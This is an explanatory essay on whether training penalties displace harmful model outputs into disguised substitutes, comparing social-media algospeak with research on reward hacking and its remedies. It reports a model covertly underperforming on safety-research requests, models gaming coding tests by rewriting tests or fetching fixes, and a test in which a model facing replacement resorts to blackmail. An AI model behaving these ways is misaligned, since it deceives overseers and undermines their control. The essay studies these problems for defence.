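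Displacement is a plausible explanation here. If training penalised both open refusals and help with anything dubious, quietly doing less would go unpenalised. Two of OpenAI's findings fit this explanation. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, and in one test a program that graded answers during this training scored covert underperformance above both open refusal and full completion.

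But OpenAI did not find the cause and could not establish that this grader was responsible, so nothing shows that a penalty on refusing produced the behaviour. Another possible cause was a set of example answers used in an earlier stage of training. Subtracting the parameter changes associated with these examples made the gap disappear, but further experiments did not show that the examples alone could explain the behaviour. Astra also still openly refused 1.63% of safety requests and 0.56% of requests about capabilities when OpenAI's employees used it in their own work. A fall in open refusals as silent ones increased would have been better evidence of substitution.

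OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. When the instructions also told Astra to be careful, the gap grew by half. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly suggests that safety research resembles the requests models learn to refuse, but not closely enough to set off an outright refusal. For example, a researcher testing a monitor may well ask for a model that can evade it. On this account, the behaviour is closer to over-refusal than to displacement, except that the user can't see it. A researcher can switch to another model after an open refusal, but if they don't notice that the work is poor, they may conclude that a good idea has failed.

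OpenAI also searched Astra's written reasoning and found no evidence that the model was strategically hiding its abilities or obstructing safety research. OpenAI could not rule out motives that Astra did not write down. In general, penalising what models write in their reasoning can hide their intent without removing it.

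## How people reword what platforms punish, and what carries over to models

Social media has many more examples of substitution than the experiments with models. Users have used algospeak for years, and its best-known word is probably "unalive", which can mean "dead", "kill" or "suicide". If people get round a penalty this readily, models might too. But people reword for reasons that a model may not share, and much of what they reword was never harmful.

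### The main forms of algospeak

Most algospeak changes a word's spelling, sound or meaning while leaving enough for followers to understand it. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, collected 70 codes from news stories and social media posts. Yates (2024), in *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, interviewed Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist at the University of Illinois who studies how TikTok users censor their own language. Between them they give examples of all the common forms:

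| Form | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Respelling | auti$m, le$bean | autism, lesbian |
| Sound-alike | seggs, sir-come-sized | sex, circumcised |
| Rhyme | corn | porn |
| Euphemism or new word | unalive, accountant | kill or die, sex worker |
| Emoji | a tooth or a toilet | white, as in "white people" |

Users also combine these forms. Some wrote "lesbian" as "le$bean", which TikTok's text-to-speech feature read aloud as "le dollar bean". That phrase caught on after a lesbian couple used it in a video. Calhoun notes that such codes rely on shared knowledge, so using one shows that a person belongs to the group. Other codes express an opinion, as when critics of Israel's war in Gaza write "Isnotreal" for "Israel". People may keep using these codes because they like them, regardless of what an algorithm does.

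PBS, the American public broadcaster, describes a looser kind of sound-alike that keeps mainly the rhythm of the original, such as "panini" for "pandemic". In *@lgosp3@k*, the linguist erynn young also describes methods that don't change spelling. An English speaker can write "phoque", the French word for "seal", because it sounds like an English swear word. A creator can also label a video of a real person in revealing clothes "fake body", hoping the algorithm will classify the nudity as artificial.

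### The euphemism treadmill

People replaced awkward words long before algorithms penalised them. The psychologist Steven Pinker named one version of this the euphemism treadmill. A polite word replaces one that has become offensive, but people associate the new word with the same thing, and eventually it becomes offensive too. Doctors once used "idiot" and "imbecile" as technical terms for people with intellectual disabilities. "Mentally retarded" was a kinder replacement until it also became an insult.

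The euphemism treadmill continues because everyone understands each new word. Algospeak depends on followers understanding a word that the algorithm doesn't recognise, so a coded word could last indefinitely if the algorithm never came to recognise it. "Unalive" has lasted for years. According to WBUR (2026), a Boston radio station, it spread from a Spider-Man cartoon for children to mental health communities on TikTok trying to avoid censorship. People now also use it where there is no algorithm to avoid. The linguist Adam Aleksic told WILL, a public broadcaster in Illinois, that a Seattle museum described Kurt Cobain as having "unalived himself", and that schoolchildren write about Hamlet's thoughts of unaliving himself.

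Because of the treadmill, a developer who bans a list of words will have to keep adding to it as long as people want to express the same meaning. The treadmill doesn't show how much of that meaning disappears with each addition, which is what the diversion share measures.

### Banned tags on Instagram

The most thorough measurements come from Instagram. In 2012, it tried to hide posts that promote eating disorders by removing tags such as "thighgap" and "thinspiration" from its search results. It left other tags searchable but added warnings and links to sources of help. People could still use the banned tags in their posts, so the penalty was a smaller audience.

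Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) summarises Stevie Chancellor, Munmun De Choudhury and colleagues' study of 2.5 million pro-eating-disorder Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014. Users largely stopped using the banned tags and invented variants such as "thynspiration" and "thygap". The 17 moderated tags had about 40 variants each, and "thighgap" alone had 107. Posts with the new tags received 15–30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. They also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders.

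These figures don't establish Georgia Tech's conclusion that the ban made things worse. Removing a tag from search makes posts with that tag harder to find, so some of the difference in likes may come from the originals losing likes. If posts with either kind of tag would normally get 100 likes and the ban cut the originals to 80, the variants would have 25% more likes than the originals without having gained any. The darker content may reflect who used the variants. If the people in most distress were the most likely to adopt them, the variants would collect the worst posts even if nobody had changed what they posted. The summary also doesn't compare the total amount of harmful material with what there would have been without the ban.

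Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, re-examined the data to find out who was responsible for the new spellings. They measured each variant's distance from the original by counting the letters someone would have to insert, delete or replace. "Anarexia" is one edit from "anorexia", and "anoreksya" is three. Over time the variants became more common and more distant from the original. Twitter data from the same period showed no such rapid growth, which makes it much more likely that Instagram's ban was the cause.

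Some variants were not evasions, though. Two of the three most common variants one edit away were "bulimic" and "eatingdisorders", ordinary words that people would use without any ban. Variants one edit away appeared in 41% of the posts, compared with 10% for those four edits away.

The study also gives a surprising answer to the question of who changed their spelling. One regression estimates how the log-odds that a post contains a variant depend on the weeks since the member's first post, the weeks until their last, and the date. As a week passes for one member, all three change:

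$$-0.00456 - 0.00294 + 0.00529 = -0.00221.$$

Over a year, this lowers the odds for that member by about 11%, but the odds for someone who reaches the same stage of membership a year later are about 32% higher. Stewart and colleagues conclude that existing members were slowly moving away from the variants and that the rise came from newcomers. Many of the people using the new tags may never have used the banned ones, having learned the community's current vocabulary when they joined.

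The nearest equivalent to a newcomer on a platform is probably a new model whose pretraining data includes the codes people invented after a ban, since a single training run has no newcomers.

Newcomers who used the more distant spellings also tended to stay longer, and posts with more distant spellings got more likes, even after Stewart and colleagues controlled for members' popularity. A substitute could therefore bring rewards in this community that the original did not, and a reward model that scores unusual wording higher could have the same effect.

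### When the original was harmless

Instagram was trying to hide material that can seriously harm people, but a lot of algospeak protects legitimate speech. Klug and colleagues interviewed 19 TikTok creators from the United States, Britain and Canada in the summer of 2022. Many had received violation notices, all of them for videos the researchers judged harmless. One queer creator used an anti-gay slur in a reclaimed sense, but TikTok always removed it as hate speech, so the creator switched to the letter "f" followed by a baguette emoji. Another, who made educational videos about sexual assault, had a video removed for harassment after using the word "harassment" in its text.

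This sample can't show how much algospeak is harmless, because Klug and colleagues found their interviewees by searching for codes and left out any video that showed extremism or graphic violence. In the research for *@lgosp3@k*, young also came across no hate speech in algospeak but warns that the same methods could be used to hide it. The dogwhistles that Mendelsohn and colleagues collected show that people do use coded language to express hatred.

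Tanaya Narendra, an Indian doctor who teaches sexual health on Instagram, told Hindustan Times in August 2026 that Meta had stopped recommending her account to non-followers. She now spells "sex" as "seggs" in her subtitles, though she encourages people to use the correct words for their bodies. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle uses symbols and numbers to disguise words in its news videos about drugs and extremism, according to *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*. It avoids euphemisms because they may make sense only in one language or group.

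Displacement means a rise in bad output, so a doctor who writes "seggs" instead of "sex" is not an example of it. The problem there is an overly broad penalty, like the toxicity filters that made models worse at writing about gay people and actresses. If a developer penalised sexual words and the model began to write "seggs" in its medical answers, the answers would be sillier but no more harmful. Anyone who counted coded words would still record a great deal of displacement. To measure it properly, they would have to decode each answer and judge whether its meaning is harmful.

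A substitute word can cause problems even when it is harmless in itself. Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill “unalive”*, points out that some people filter out subjects that upset them. A filter for "suicide" doesn't catch "unalive", so the people who most need to avoid the subject may still come across it. Codes can also confuse the audience. The comedian Alex Pearlman began calling the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man" after TikTok removed several of his videos about Epstein in one day, and he says many viewers won't know whom he means.

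### Penalties that may not exist

Pearlman never learned which rule the videos had broken. For *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), BBC News asked the platforms whether they punish particular words. YouTube said it has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok gave similar answers. If this is true, some users are trying to avoid a penalty that doesn't exist.

The clearest example is from August 2025, when thousands of people posted about a made-up music festival in Los Angeles as code for protests against immigration raids. They believed that platforms were hiding news of the protests, but Aleksic told BBC News that there was no evidence of this. The coded videos did better than plain ones about the protests because viewers enjoyed being in on the secret, and people took the difference as proof of censorship.

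An imagined penalty is hard to disprove, because people who believe in it stop using the plain word and never find out what would have happened. Dash makes a similar point about "unalive". When a video does badly, its creator usually can't tell whether the algorithm penalised a word or viewers were bored. A few of the creators Klug and colleagues interviewed also had doubts, and one called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

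Some penalties are real. Instagram banned tags in 2012. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress videos by people who were "ugly", poor or disabled, and Meta openly reduced the reach of political content between 2023 and 2025. The TikTok interview study also searched the app for its 70 codes. Three of them, including "kermit sewer slide" (commit suicide), brought up a crisis line or a reminder of the app's rules instead of videos. TikTok evidently recognised those three phrases in searches, but that is different from demoting every video that contains them.

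The largest study of how people reword what platforms punish looks at Chinese video creators, whose platforms enforce both their own rules and the government's. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, examined the captions of 200,913 videos that summarise films, which often involve murder and drugs. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also post on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Zhao counted only words in which creators had replaced Chinese characters with Latin letters, such as 精L for 精灵 ("elf"). Zhao used a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 20 examples, to suggest what each altered word stood for, then checked every suggestion by hand to produce a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms.

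About 80% of the channels altered words at least once, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. Even words about killing, which creators altered most, appeared in their normal form more than 94% of the time:

| Subject | Share of words altered |
|---|---|
| Killing | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4.3% |
| Weapons | 3.5% |
| Death | 3.2% |
| Sex | 2.7% |
| "Most", "first" and similar words | 1.8% |

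The word "first" in the last row is inoffensive, but Chinese law prohibits absolute claims in advertisements, and many online merchants have been penalised under it. Platforms wrote the ban into their own policies, and some creators now avoid such words even in film summaries. Douyin's vice-president has said that the restriction applies only to people selling things and that many of the supposed bans are just rumours, but creators went on altering the words. Zhao concludes that beliefs about moderation shape algospeak more than the actual rules do.

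Creators don't seem to agree on what the rules are, either. Zhao restored a sample of the captions to their original wording and ran them through two commercial programs that creators use to check for risky words. The programs flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, but also flagged thousands of words that nobody had altered.

Creators altered words less often in the 498 videos in which they read out an advertisement, even though they had money at stake. The rate of alteration was 1.3 percentage points lower in these videos, after allowing for caption length and channel size. The rate was higher for "most" and "first", at 3.0% compared with 2.2% in other videos that the same channels posted on the same day. For words about drugs it was lower, at 2.6% compared with 5.4%. Creators may have followed the rule they knew about and worried less about the others, but Zhao found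 no clear explanation.

Some subjects, including President Xi Jinping and LGBTQ topics, hardly appear in the dictionary. Zhao suggests that creators expect such severe punishment for these that they avoid them altogether, although film summaries would rarely mention Xi anyway. In a more definite case, the Indian comedian Danish Sait filmed an episode of a series in a gun shop but never uploaded it, because friends warned that YouTube might take down the video or the channel. Videos that people never post leave no codes for researchers to count, so studies of algospeak record the people who reworded their message and miss those who gave up. This makes substitution look more common than it is.

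### Whether a model has a message to protect

A creator who wants to talk about suicide already has a message and looks for words the platform won't punish. A model instead assigns a probability to each possible output given a prompt, so if a penalty removes a slur, usually nothing requires the model to express the slur's meaning another way.

However, the prompt or the reward can give the model a fixed message to convey. A user may demand an insult, or ask the model to translate, summarise or reword a text that contains one. In the training for rewriting toxic sentences, part of the reward depended on keeping the original meaning, so the model was in much the same position as a TikTok creator who rewords a message to avoid a penalty.

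Researchers could test the effect of this difference by penalising the same slurs in two copies of a model while training one copy on open-ended stories and the other on translation. If models substitute for the same reason people do, the diversion share should be much higher for translation, because a translation that leaves out the insult is a bad translation.

### Who plays the audience

Algospeak lets people avoid a platform's penalties and still get attention from their followers. It works only if followers understand the code and the algorithm fails to recognise it.

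During training, an answer's effect on the model depends only on how it is scored. When one reward model judges the whole answer, it serves as both moderator and audience. If it recognises a coded insult, it can penalise the answer. If it misses the insult, the answer may escape a penalty, but the reward model has no basis for rewarding it for conveying one. Either way, the model being trained gains nothing from getting the insult across in code.

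The situation changes when one grader scores helpfulness or meaning and another scores safety. The first can then act as the followers and the second as the platform's algorithm. Take the ordinary prompt from earlier, with 10% slurs, 5% coded insults and 85% harmless text. Suppose that the helpfulness grader wants the insult, and that its reward makes any output it recognises as one 20 times more likely relative to harmless text. The safety penalty makes any output that it recognises 1,000 times less likely. At the optimum, the relative weight of a coded insult is

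$$0.05 \times 20^{\,q} \times 1000^{-u},$$

where $q$ is how often the helpfulness grader recognises a coded insult and $u$ is how often the safety grader does. Both graders always recognise slurs.

| Helpfulness grader recognises the code | Safety grader recognises the code | Coded insults before the penalty | Coded insults after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| Half the time | Never | 7.3% | 21% |
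| Always | Never | 26% | 54% |
| Always | Half the time | 26% | 3.6% |

In the third row, coded insults more than double, so the model behaves much like a community of determined users. In the last row, coded insults fall sharply, even though the safety grader misses half of them. The grader doesn't have to catch every instance when the penalty is severe, because training responds to the average score.

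This result assumes that the misses are random. If the safety grader always caught the same half of the codes and missed the rest, the model could use the undetected half. If all the codes were equally likely at the start, coded insults would make up about 37% of outputs after the penalty. A classifier with consistent gaps is therefore much worse than one that makes the same number of mistakes at random.

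Displacement that resembles algospeak is thus most likely when a developer pairs a helpfulness grader that understands coded language with a surface classifier that does not. Language models can understand coded language. In Zhao's study, GPT-4o worked out thousands of altered words from context, and a person weeded out its mistakes. If the same kind of model graded both helpfulness and safety, the safety grader would be more likely to catch any code that the helpfulness grader understood.

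People also need their followers to understand a substitute, so it can't move too far from the original. Deutsche Welle, for example, stays close by preferring symbols to euphemisms. If a model isn't rewarded for being understood, its substitute doesn't need to stay close and might be a change of subject, a refusal or a stock phrase.

### What users contribute

A released model has a real audience, because its users can understand a coded insult and enjoy it. Their reaction changes the model only if the developer trains it on their ratings or conversations. In that case, users who want forbidden content may give high ratings to answers that supply it in disguise, and the reward model may learn to score such answers highly too.

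Users can also introduce coded words themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot about "unaliving" makes the word more likely in its reply, even if the model has never been penalised, because models tend to continue in the style of the text they receive. Suppose a developer penalises explicit answers about suicide and later finds more euphemisms in the model's conversations. The model may have changed, or users may have learned to phrase their questions differently. To separate the two effects, the developer has to give the old and new versions of the model the same prompts.

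### Rumours and scores

People guess what platforms penalise from rumours, removed videos and disappointing view counts. In reinforcement learning, a penalty changes a model only through the scores its outputs receive. A rumour alone therefore shouldn't lead a model in training to develop anything like the music festival code; the code would have to earn a higher reward.

Over-refusal can look like the same needless caution, but it may have a different cause. A creator who is afraid to write "kill" believes the platform will punish the word, while a model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process may just be treating the request like a similarly worded harmful one. Telling the creator that the word is allowed might help, though Douyin's experience isn't encouraging.

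A ban in the prompt resembles the human case more than a trained penalty does, because the model receives a stated rule and has to work around it while still completing the task. The experiments with Taboo cards and overused names mostly used such bans, so people's behaviour on TikTok is probably a better guide to experiments like these than to what happens after training.

### Where the codes come from

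A community can search for codes far more widely than one person can. Thousands of users try different spellings, others copy the ones that seem to work, and newcomers learn the latest versions. Some creators Klug and colleagues interviewed had come to think that TikTok could recognise written codes, so they switched to emojis. One suggested that widened eyes and a nod would be even harder to detect. In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce a new code by chance before reward can make it more common.

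But a model's pretraining data already contains the codes that people have invented. The model may learn these euphemisms as well as the plain words, which would make it more likely to use the euphemisms from the start. This seems more probable than Dash's worry that AI systems trained on an internet full of euphemisms will know little about subjects that people can't name on the major platforms, such as genocide. Such ignorance seems unlikely for genocide, which books, newspapers and encyclopedias discuss in plain language.

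That matters for displacement because an output's gain at the optimum depends on its starting probability. If training on web text had led the model to write coded insults on the ordinary prompt 10% of the time instead of 5%, at the expense of harmless text, the diversion share would double to 11%. The model's first substitutes should therefore be old codes that are common online, such as "unalive" and "seggs", which a developer can look up before training. Codes the model invents should appear later, if at all, and mainly in long training runs where one grader rewards the meaning and another repeatedly fails to detect it.

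## Whether wider or differently aimed penalties reduce displacement

If a penalty on slurs doesn't cover coded insults, the obvious remedy is to penalise those too. This should appeal to people who expect persistence, since they think each harm stays at its old level until a developer targets it. People who expect displacement doubt that the list of penalties would ever be complete. People who expect suppression to spread would rather aim one penalty at whatever the harms have in common. Developers have tried both approaches, and have also tried rewarding better answers and teaching models the reasons for a rule. Much of the evidence comes from cheating on programming tasks, where bad outputs are easier to recognise.

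### Longer lists

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, was unusually thorough in trying to complete such a list. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training two large models by reinforcement learning, mostly on coding. In a typical task, the model repairs a program and earns a reward if the result passes a set of tests. It can also pass by finding someone else's repair. When one task involved a bug in pytest, a tool for testing Python programs, the model installed a newer release of pytest and looked for the fix there.

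The researchers deleted leftover files that could reveal a solution, removed later versions from each project's history and restricted internet access. They then had an AI agent search for other ways to cheat, starting from known examples. It found many that the researchers had not seen in training. They closed these and ran the agent again, and it found more. They repeated this until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

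Finding none proves only that this agent had run out of successful ideas. Suppose it made 1,000 independent attempts and all of them failed. The chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 0.3%, because

$$(1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05.$$

Each step of MiMo's training used about 25,000 attempts. At a success rate of 0.3%, about 75 of them would cheat successfully, and training would reinforce that cheating. The model also changes during training, so it may later try things the agent did not.

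Xiaomi's researchers expected new exploits to appear and kept checking for them during training. On many of the coding tasks, another model compared attempts at the same task and set the reward of any confirmed cheat to zero. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the run, but that figure leaves out any cheating the checks missed.

There is also weak evidence of displacement. Models trained without this grader increasingly wrote code that hid errors, relaxed checks or changed settings just for the evaluation. The grader also ranked passing solutions by quality, and models trained with it tended to write smaller and cleaner repairs. But this compares training with and without the grader, not before and after Xiaomi closed the loopholes, so these behaviours may come from pressure to pass tests rather than from closing the loopholes.

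Closing a loophole is also more final than penalising an output, because the model can no longer use the loophole at all. For example, a developer can delete a file that contains the answer. There is no similar way to remove a word like "cosmopolitan", and penalising every use of it would mostly suppress harmless sentences.

### Penalties on meaning

A developer can have another model judge whether an answer has the fault in question, instead of listing bad outputs. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested this on small models learning to solve LeetCode programming problems. The models could edit the tests that checked their answers, though nobody suggested it.

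In the first ten or so training steps, the models often cheated by rewriting the tests, but their programs failed the new checks. They then went back to trying to solve the problems. From about step 25 they cheated again, this time replacing the tests with print statements that always passed.

Whether cheating returned depended on how much reward the model could earn by solving problems honestly. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to cheating, although Llama 3.2 3B did. Cheating also returned sooner when Wu and Tang lowered the limit on how many correct answers could count towards each update. This resembles the earlier hostile prompt, where the substitute gains most because the model has few good alternatives.

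For one remedy, Wu and Tang asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether each answer appeared to exploit the evaluator, without mentioning test rewriting, and penalised the answers it flagged. For another, they wrote pairs of sentences about taking a shortcut and doing the job properly, mostly on subjects other than coding. The average difference in the model's internal activations gave them a "shortcut direction". If an answer scored above its group's average on this direction, they changed its reward from $r$ to

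$$r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations above average and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. At $\alpha = 2$, an answer barely above average loses its whole reward. One standard deviation above average turns the full reward of 3.5 into about −1.6.

Wu and Tang also tried subtracting points for a high shortcut score, and removing the shortcut direction from the activations while the model wrote. The models could edit the tests when Wu and Tang measured cheating, but not when they measured problems solved.

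| | Phi-4-mini: cheated | LeetCode solved | HumanEval solved | Llama 3.2 3B: cheated | LeetCode solved | HumanEval solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% |
| Direction removed while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 60.9% | 53.4% | 3.0% | 44.5% |
| Points subtracted | 64.8% | 4.2% | 58.9% | 47.8% | 3.0% | 43.2% |
| Judge model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 61.2% | 23.6% | 4.3% | 45.1% |
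| Reward multiplied, as in the formula | 24.9% | 12.0% | 65.2% | 15.1% | 5.1% | 47.6% |
| Trained with no access to the tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% |

Among the models trained with access to the tests, the Phi-4-mini versions all scored 48–51% on MBPP, a third collection of programming problems, and the Llama versions all scored 40–42%.

The judge model cut cheating by about 70% without being told what to look for. Multiplying the reward worked better, and it also worked on two newer models, Qwen3 4B and 8B, where cheating fell from 75–79% to 16–18%. For Phi-4-mini, raising the strength of the multiplication, $\alpha$, from 1 to 2 cut cheating from 84.0% to 24.9%, while further increases made little difference. No remedy was nearly as effective as denying the models access to the tests, which Wu and Tang agree is generally simpler.

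The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained on an AI judge's scores inherits the judge's blind spots. If developers keep updating both, the model and the judge may settle on the same blind spots instead of eliminating them. This risk is small when the offence is as blatant as rewriting a test, as in *Countdown-Code*, because there is little room to disguise the act. A judge looking for hateful meaning has a harder task because it must recognise when "cosmopolitan" is used to mean "Jewish".

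Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, try to find the gaps before they matter. They train one model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a reward model by exploiting its weaknesses. A second program, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker tries to fool the Auditor, and the Auditor learns from the Hacker's successes. When the developer later trains the real model, each answer's reward $R$ becomes

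$$R \cdot A^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the severity. In one test on answers with equally high rewards, the Auditor gave genuine answers an average of 0.89 and exploitative ones 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer at the first average keeps 79% of its reward and one at the second keeps about 4%.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, Llama 3.1 8B gamed the tests in 56.9% of its coding answers. With the Auditor, the figure fell to 18.4%, and the model solved slightly more problems. Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model once on the Hacker's answers, which is closer to adding items to a list of penalised behaviours. The model then gamed the tests in 32.3% of its answers. They attribute the difference to the Auditor's continued checking, since a model can eventually get around a one-time fix. But they don't update the Auditor during the final training either, so its advantage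 may come from reading the activations instead of a single score.

Their most useful result for the question of displacement shows what happened when they trained the Auditor on only one kind of exploit:

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Padded answers | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
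| Gaming of code tests | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Every exploit became less common, whichever one the Auditor had learned to detect. The sycophancy Auditor lowered sycophancy by 34 percentage points and code gaming by 13, a diversion share of about −39%. The other exploits may have become less common because the Auditor could partly detect them too, rather than because suppressing one exploit suppresses others. An Auditor trained on sycophancy can recognise some padded answers and so penalise them directly. It was much worse at recognising code gaming, which fell much less.

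An important weakness of the method is that the Auditor learns what a genuine answer looks like mainly from answers that people preferred. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss failures that come from flaws in those preferences. If raters don't notice a dogwhistle and prefer the answer that contains it, the Auditor will learn to treat such answers as good.

### A separate correction for each harm

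Another approach is to treat each harm separately. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) fits a model with six adapters, small sets of extra parameters that a developer can switch on when needed. Five of them rewrite answers that contain profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour or violence, and the sixth covers a general category of harm. A further adapter, the router, reads an answer and chooses which of the six to use. The adapters correct answers after the model has written them, so they don't penalise the model, but this approach also needs a category for every harm.

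Two AI judges compared each corrected answer with the original. With a 2-billion-parameter model on one set of test prompts, they preferred the correction 95–97% of the time for violence but only 56–67% of the time for sexual content. Campbell and colleagues note that the same model did about as well without the adapters when simply asked to fix the answers.

Campbell and colleagues don't report how correcting one harm changes the others. The judges used the criteria for the harm in question, so a correction that removed the profanity from an answer but added a stereotype could still have won. The researchers list the focus on a single harm as a limitation, since real answers may contain several.

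In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) did measure how reducing one kind of bias affected others. In ten models, they tried to reduce bias about race, religion, gender or profession, one at a time. They used four techniques: an instruction in the prompt, two ways of altering the model's activations, and an edit to its parameters. After each of the 160 attempts, they measured all four biases.

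Their test gives the model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and compares the probabilities of three continuations. One is a stereotype ("He doesn't speak English"), one contradicts it, and one is irrelevant ("Dogs have funny tails"). If $L$ is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a relevant continuation to the irrelevant one, and $S$ is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, the overall score is

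$$L \times \frac{\min(S,\, 100 - S)}{50}.$$

Chand and colleagues found that the score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, while 31.5% of the scores for other biases got significantly worse. They conclude that reducing one bias often worsens another.

But the score mixes bias with coherence. A model with $L = 95$ and $S = 60$ scores 76. If a technique removed the bias completely, so that $S = 50$, but lowered $L$ to 75, the score would fall to 75. Some of the damage may therefore be general harm to the model's language. The average score for profession fell by 3.2 points whether the techniques targeted race or profession. When a technique doesn't reduce the bias it targets, its effects on other biases can't be displacement.

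Preference for stereotypes, measured separately, fell for the targeted bias in 72.5% of attempts with parameter edits but in under half of attempts with each of the other techniques. Chand and colleagues found many attempts in which the targeted stereotype weakened and others strengthened. Some of these results may be due to chance, especially for religion, which had only 78 test items, so one item changes its percentage by 1.3 points. None of the techniques was a training penalty, but the experiment measured every harm after each attempt to reduce one, which is necessary for testing displacement.

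### Rewarding a better answer

A developer can also reward good alternatives to the suppressed output, so that the probability it loses moves to them. OpenAI's safe completions, the training method for GPT-5, applies this idea by setting the reward to helpfulness multiplied by safety. An answer can score high on helpfulness without doing what the user asked, for instance by explaining the risk and suggesting a safe alternative. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that offers other help.

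The earlier formula for the optimum shows why this could work. On the hostile prompt, with 60% slurs, 30% coded insults and 10% harmless text, removing only the slurs raises coded insults to 75%. Now suppose the developer also rewards good harmless answers, enough to make them 20 times more likely relative to coded insults. Coded insults then make up

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 20 \times 0.1} \approx 13\%$$

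of outputs. They fall by more than half although nobody penalised them, and the diversion share changes from 75% to about −28%. This works only if the grader can tell a harmless answer from a coded insult. If it gives both the same bonus, coded insults go back to 75%.

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with training that rewarded refusals, using two otherwise matched models and about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's purpose was unclear, and about equally safe when it was plainly harmless or malicious. Safe answers to malicious prompts also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

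Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the other model. The share they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower. They found the new model's answers more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time.

The main objection is that a partial answer can reveal more than a refusal. Safety did fall slightly on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. Their tests also covered harms that OpenAI's policy already names, such as hate and erotic content. Safety held steady or improved in most of those categories, but this doesn't show what happens to harms the policy leaves out.

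### Teaching the reasons

If a model understands why a rule exists, it may apply the reason to cases the rule doesn't mention. OpenAI's training for safe completions includes a step in this direction. The model first answers while it can see the written policy, then learns to reproduce its reasoning and answer without the policy. Xiaomi did something similar at an earlier stage of training, using examples in which MiMo noticed it was about to cheat, explained the mistake and changed course.

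Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* compares this approach with narrow training. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model runs a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to blackmail someone. Training on very similar situations greatly reduced blackmail but did not improve the model's results on a separate automated behaviour assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

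This looks like persistence, and Anthropic warns that such training is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of principles for it, worked better. Combined with stories about AI systems that behave well, these documents cut blackmail-type misbehaviour by more than a factor of three, even though they did not resemble the test.

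*Model Spec Midtraining*, from May 2026, tests the effect of the reasons more directly. The researchers first trained models on documents explaining a specification, a written account of how the model should behave and why, and then on examples of the behaviour. In a toy version, models trained on different specifications were then given identical examples of preferences about cheese, and they showed different values on unrelated subjects such as art and transport. In a more serious version, Anthropic found that the method made simple conversations more effective as training for the email test, even though none of them involved a situation like the one in the test.

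The content of the specification also mattered. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that explanations of the values behind the rules generalised better than lists of rules. Models that had only the rules tended to reinterpret them to justify harm. For example, a model told to prevent irreversible actions might argue that its own deletion was one, and so get around the rule by following its wording. The researchers had not tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

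Training a model on documents about well-behaved AI may not improve its behaviour in situations unlike those in the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment on a model the size of o4-mini. The documents improved behaviour in situations close to those they described, but on agentic tests, where the model acts for itself, the result was indistinguishable from using no such documents. In ordinary chats, documents about good AI behaviour and documents about bad AI behaviour led to similar improvements, so their message can't have been the cause. More reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents on every test that differed from the training.

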